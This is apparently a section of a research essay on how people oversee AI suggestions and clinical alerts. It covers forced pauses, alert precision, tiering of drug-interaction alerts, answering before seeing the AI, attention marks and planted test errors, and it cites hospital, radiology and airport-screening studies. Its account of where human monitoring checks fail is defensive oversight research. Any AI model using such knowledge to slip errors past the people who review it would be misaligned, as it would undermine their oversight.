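The hospital trials tested whether clinicians catch mistakes in their own orders, not in an AI's suggestions. A clinician with the wrong record open already knows who the right patient is and needs only a reminder to check, but someone reviewing an AI's suggestion may not know the right answer, and pausing won't help them learn it.

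Retyping should carry over best to cases where the person knows what they intended. Before an AI agent deletes a folder, for example, it could ask the user to type the name of the folder they expect to lose, and compare that with what the command would delete. A trading system could do the same with the total value of an order. Retyping wouldn't help with a request to run "python3 setup.py", because the user has no expectation about the file's contents.

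The same calculation of time spent per error averted applies to AI suggestions. Suppose a pause takes 3.2 seconds per suggestion and averts 30% of an AI's errors, as the delay did for wrong-patient orders. If the AI is wrong once in 100 suggestions, users spend about 18 minutes pausing for each error averted. If it is wrong once in 1,000, they spend about 3 hours. A pause that was worthwhile when an organisation introduced it can therefore become a waste of time as the AI improves, unless the remaining errors are more harmful.

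### Why a pause needs time to spare

A pause works by making people take a few seconds that they have but wouldn't otherwise use. Clinicians close many pop-ups in under three seconds even when they have more time, so a short delay can prevent the fastest dismissals with little downside. Emergency physicians are often in a hurry, but they can usually start an order four seconds later without harming the patient.

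Under an imposed deadline, the pause leaves less time for the check. An interpreter who speaks three seconds behind the speaker would have half a second left after a 2.5-second delay. If retyping something took 6.6 seconds, a speaker at 150 words a minute would say about 16 more words in that time. The same 6.6-second delay would make a pilot miss the five-second deadline to start climbing after a TCAS instruction.

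Asking for the person's own answer first also uses up their time. A hard limit doesn't, because engineers set it beforehand. But if it blocks something the person urgently needs to do, as happened with four patients in Philadelphia, they have to find a way around it in the little time they have.

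## Fewer prompts, better timing and planted errors

Designers who can't ask people to take more time can still change what people see and when. They can send fewer messages, hold back the AI's answer until people have their own, mark certain items for attention, or plant errors to keep people checking.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

As the earlier example of 1,000 prescriptions showed, most warnings can be false when the danger is rare. Suppose again that 1% of drug orders are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders, which is its *sensitivity*, and leaves 95% of the safe ones unflagged, which is its *specificity*. Bayes' rule gives its *precision*, the share of alerts that are right:

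precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The software raises 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alerts are correct. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are 99 safe orders for every dangerous one. With the same software, 67% of alerts would be correct if 10% of orders were dangerous, and less than 2% would be correct if only one in 1,000 were.

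Catching more of the dangerous orders barely raises precision, which would reach only 17% even with perfect sensitivity. Cutting false alarms, as in the earlier example, raises it far more. Designers can also raise the prevalence in the formula by limiting an alert to patients for whom the danger is more common, such as those with poor kidney function.

An alert can also be correct but not worth sending. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one in eleven alerts justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Many of the others concerned a problem the doctor was already handling.

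Doctors do respond when someone filters the alerts for them. At the teaching hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, pharmacists recommended changes to a few of the overridden orders, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. The acceptance rate may be high because a colleague is harder to ignore than a pop-up, but the pharmacists had also removed nearly all the messages that didn't matter.

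### Sorting and removing drug alerts

Hospitals can do some of this filtering in advance by ranking alerts. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined 71,350 alerts from two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One centre displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

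Prescribers accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the software at the hospital with tiers didn't let prescribers refuse those. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, because prescribers could refuse them at both hospitals. They again accepted 29% with tiers and 10% without. The designs weren't assigned at random, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

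An archived slide about these figures, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that the tiered hospital did better because fewer interruptions caused less alert fatigue. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston provided a test of that explanation in 2015, when it replaced its own records system, which had strong tiers, with one from Epic that interrupted prescribers with every interaction alert. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that these interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, while acceptance fell from 31% to 6%.

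The extra alerts were probably less important on average, but that can't be the whole explanation, because acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. Acceptance of alerts about warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin fell from 32% to 18%. The new system also let prescribers dismiss a batch of alerts with one click, as the Citigroup trader did.

In March 2016, the hospital hid the least severe interaction alerts unless a prescriber asked to see them. This halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the middle tier from 6.9% to 9.2%. Wright and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue is real but that other features, especially the loss of strong tiers, probably mattered more. The change was a weaker test of alert fatigue than the halving suggests, because prescribers still got all their alerts about allergies,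 doses and other matters, so the total fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

Acceptance can also rise without anyone changing their behaviour. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a hospital that reduced the share of orders triggering an alert from 25.6% to 16.0%. Acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. It would have risen by about this much if prescribers had always accepted about 2% of the alerts the hospital removed and 7.4% of the rest. Wright and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing each tier with itself.

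Vanderbilt University Medical Center tried a broader clean-up of its alerts in 2020. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes its Clickbusters programme, in which doctors and other staff reviewed alerts and competed for gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. In two rounds of about three months each, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts, changed 42 and switched off 10. One participant replaced a pop-up about children's high blood pressure with a small indicator beside the reading in the patient's chart.

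The hospital's software had been issuing 488,425 alerts a week, and the programme removed 71,227 of them, or about 15%. More than half of the reduction came from switching off a single alert about chronic care. McCoy and colleagues count each removed alert as a click saved, but 91% of the original alerts didn't interrupt anyone, so many of those removed may not have required a click. The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and participants spent from 2 hours to more than 20.

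Paterno and colleagues measured how often prescribers complied, and McCoy and colleagues measured how many alerts disappeared, so neither study showed that clinicians made better decisions. McCoy and colleagues give acceptance rates only for the period before the programme. Compliance can also be a misleading measure of good decisions. Wright and colleagues counted a prescriber who read a warning, kept both drugs and ordered extra blood tests as having overridden it, although monitoring the patient may have been the right response.

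### Answering before seeing the AI

People who see an AI's answer first may settle on it before they have looked properly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers straight away. The other eight had to give their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them.

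| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Right, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The two rows that separate right from wrong AI verdicts cover only the findings on which experts rarely disagree. The difference in agreement was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect such slight differences in accuracy. Both groups were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 94% of the time.

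Each verdict was either "present" or "absent", so a radiologist who was right when the AI was wrong had rejected its verdict. Those who answered first rejected 66% of wrong verdicts and 6% of right ones. Those who saw the AI at once rejected 62% and 4%. Both pairs give a d′ of about 2, so answering first seems to have made the radiologists less willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

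Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice made little use of it. They changed only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI, and they called its help useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. An organisation that has its staff answer first may be paying for advice they ignore.

The extra step didn't measurably slow the radiologists down, but they had no deadline and took over two minutes per X-ray. The experiment can't show whether people could commit to an answer within seconds. That probably depends on whether they form an answer as part of their work anyway. An interpreter who has clearly heard a number already has an answer, and a radiologist can form a rough impression of a mammogram in half a second. But an interpreter wouldn't have time to record the answer.

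A system could instead show its suggestion a moment later, without asking the person to do anything. This is worth trying because Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people overrelied more on advice they saw first, but a designer would have to test it at the speed of the actual job.

Warnings, by contrast, can come too late, because the person has already made a choice. The old system in Boston warned prescribers as soon as they selected a drug, while the new one waited until they signed the order. By then they had filled in the details and, as Wright and colleagues suggest, may have felt more committed to the order. So it may be best to show an AI's proposal after the person has formed a view, and a warning before they have put much work into acting on it.

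### Marks that direct attention

Fogliato and colleagues also found that a small mark can greatly influence what radiologists report. The AI scored its confidence in each finding from 0 to 100%, and a red triangle marked any finding scoring at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 48% of the findings that scored just above this threshold and 20% of those just below it.

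The radiologists could also see the scores, which differed by only a few points, so the triangle probably caused most of the gap. For those who answered first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The choice of threshold can therefore change a diagnosis, even though the AI's scores just above and just below it are nearly the same.

The triangle marked findings that the AI considered present. A designer could mark doubtful suggestions instead, so that people spend their time where errors are most likely. Suppose someone has five minutes to check 100 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong. The software marks 20 as doubtful, including 7 of the wrong ones. If the person reads only those 20, they have 15 seconds for each instead of 3.

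The person should also be more suspicious of marked suggestions. Among these, right ones outnumber wrong ones by about 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so weaker evidence justifies rejecting one. But the other 3 errors go through unread, and if the software bases its marks on its confidence, those will be the errors it made with high confidence.

Much of this benefit depends on moving time from one suggestion to another. An interpreter can't save seconds on an easy number and use them on a hard one. Caption editors have a little more freedom, since the text stays on the screen for a while. Staggering their audio made no significant difference, but marking doubtful words could help them find errors faster.

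People also have to respond to the mark. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers followed low-confidence suggestions almost as often as high-confidence ones. The endoscopists who treated a flickering label as a sign of doubt did adjust, but they had no time limit. The dispatchers may not have known how much less reliable an orange suggestion was. They probably had enough time to read the mark, since a colour is quick to see.

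People need more time to use the evidence behind a suggestion than to use a mark. The timed experiments about injured children and uncrewed vehicles gave little sign that showing evidence makes up for a lack of time. Evidence is most likely to help people in a hurry if they can take it in at a glance, as they can with a patient's photograph.

### False guns in real bags

Airport security officers decide "within seconds" whether a bag is harmless, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Hardly any bags contain a gun or a bomb, and people are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Making people wait before they can answer may not solve this problem, since it failed to eliminate it in earlier work cited by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

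Many airports use *threat image projection* instead. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the officer detects the threat, and the officer then learns that it was false. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

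This gives airports a large supply of known errors, which most workplaces lack. At one European airport, officers detected 88% of the planted threats. Airports can also use the records to see when attention drops. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which officers under a high workload detected 2% fewer planted items after ten minutes, and then got worse at an increasing rate.

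The 88% probably overstates how many real threats the officers would catch. When 51 of them rated a sample of the planted images, they judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% of the threats added to loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those added to a bag. Officers who do well on planted images also tend to do well in certification tests, so the scores are more useful for comparing officers than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

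An officer who stopped every bag would detect 100% of the planted images, so an airport has to count needless searches too. It also needs to plant many images per officer, because someone who detects 88% in the long run could easily score anywhere from 78% to 96% on a set of 50.

### Whether planting errors improves attention

Becker and colleagues tested this in a laboratory. Students searched for a T or an O among similar-looking shapes, and each target appeared in 10% of the displays. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target to 150 ordinary ones. Four-fifths of the planted targets were one letter, and the rest were the other.

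In the ordinary displays, students found 78.9% of the targets that matched the frequently planted kind, up from 70.5% without planting. For the other kind, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment, planting other targets did not improve detection of a target that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking in another group showed that students first looked at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often.

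False alarms stayed below 2%, which suggests that the students got better at finding targets rather than more willing to report them. But false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′. In a harder task, planted errors could also make people reject more correct suggestions, because errors would seem more common than they are.

Planting targets helped even when students got no feedback afterwards on which displays contained a planted target. Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to targets seeming more common, but they still recommend feedback, partly because students who got it did better overall. They also cite research in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than those that hadn't, though the two groups of airports may differ in other ways.

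The laboratory block had 30 real targets, so the average improvement of 5.7 percentage points meant fewer than two extra finds for 50 planted displays, or about one for every 29. If only one suggestion in 1,000 were wrong, the same planting rate and improvement would mean about 5,800 planted errors for each extra real error caught. The benefit could be larger when errors are that rare, because people miss more of them to begin with, but an organisation would need to measure it before committing so much staff time.

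The bigger difficulty for AI oversight is that people got no better at spotting the target that wasn't planted. A hospital can plant only the kinds of AI error it knows about, so its doctors might get better at catching wrong doses but no better at catching a new kind of mistake introduced by the next software version.

### Planting errors where people can get hurt

An officer who misses a planted gun puts nobody at risk, because the gun isn't in the bag. An AI company can plant a dangerous permission request just as safely, as Anthropic did with its testers, as long as the software never runs the command.

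A planted drug order needs more safeguards. The software would have to withdraw a wrong dose as soon as the doctor accepted it, before a pharmacist or nurse could act on it. If the withdrawal failed, the test could injure a patient. The doctor would also spend time on a false problem while a real patient waited.

People may act on a planted error before anyone can correct it. An endoscopist who believed a false label might remove tissue immediately, and an interpreter would say a planted number aloud. Tests with recorded cases avoid this danger. Becker and colleagues suggest that a clinic could mix scans with known cancers into the new ones a radiologist reads.

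A trading desk could plant an oversized order and block it before it reached the exchange. If the block failed, the order could move prices, as Citigroup's order did. Even if the block worked, a trader who stopped to investigate might delay a genuine order while the market moved. A simulated market would remove both risks, but traders who knew they were in a simulation might pay more attention than usual.

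### Matching the design to the time available

Sorting or removing messages takes none of the person's time, so it can help under either kind of time pressure. Whether the other designs help depends more on what the person already knows and whether a mistake can still be undone.

| Design | Where it fits | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort alerts by severity | Both; tested at self-chosen speed | 29% of moderate alerts accepted, against 10% without tiers | Experts have to rank the alerts; wrong hard stops can delay treatment |
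| Hide the least severe alerts | Both; tested at self-chosen speed | Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7% | Any useful warnings among those hidden |
| Have staff review alerts (Clickbusters) | Both; tested at self-chosen speed | About 15% fewer alerts; effect on decisions not reported | About 120 hours of preparation, plus 2 to 20 or more hours per participant |
| Person answers before seeing the AI | Self-chosen speed; imposed deadlines only if the person already has an answer | Right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% | Less use of correct advice; no measurable extra time without a deadline |
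| Mark selected items | Both, if people can read the mark at a glance | 48% of findings reported just above the threshold, 20% just below | People may neglect unmarked items |
| Plant known errors | Both, if a planted error can't cause harm | 78.9% of frequently planted targets found, against 70.5% | About 29 planted displays per extra find in the laboratory; no gain for a kind never planted |
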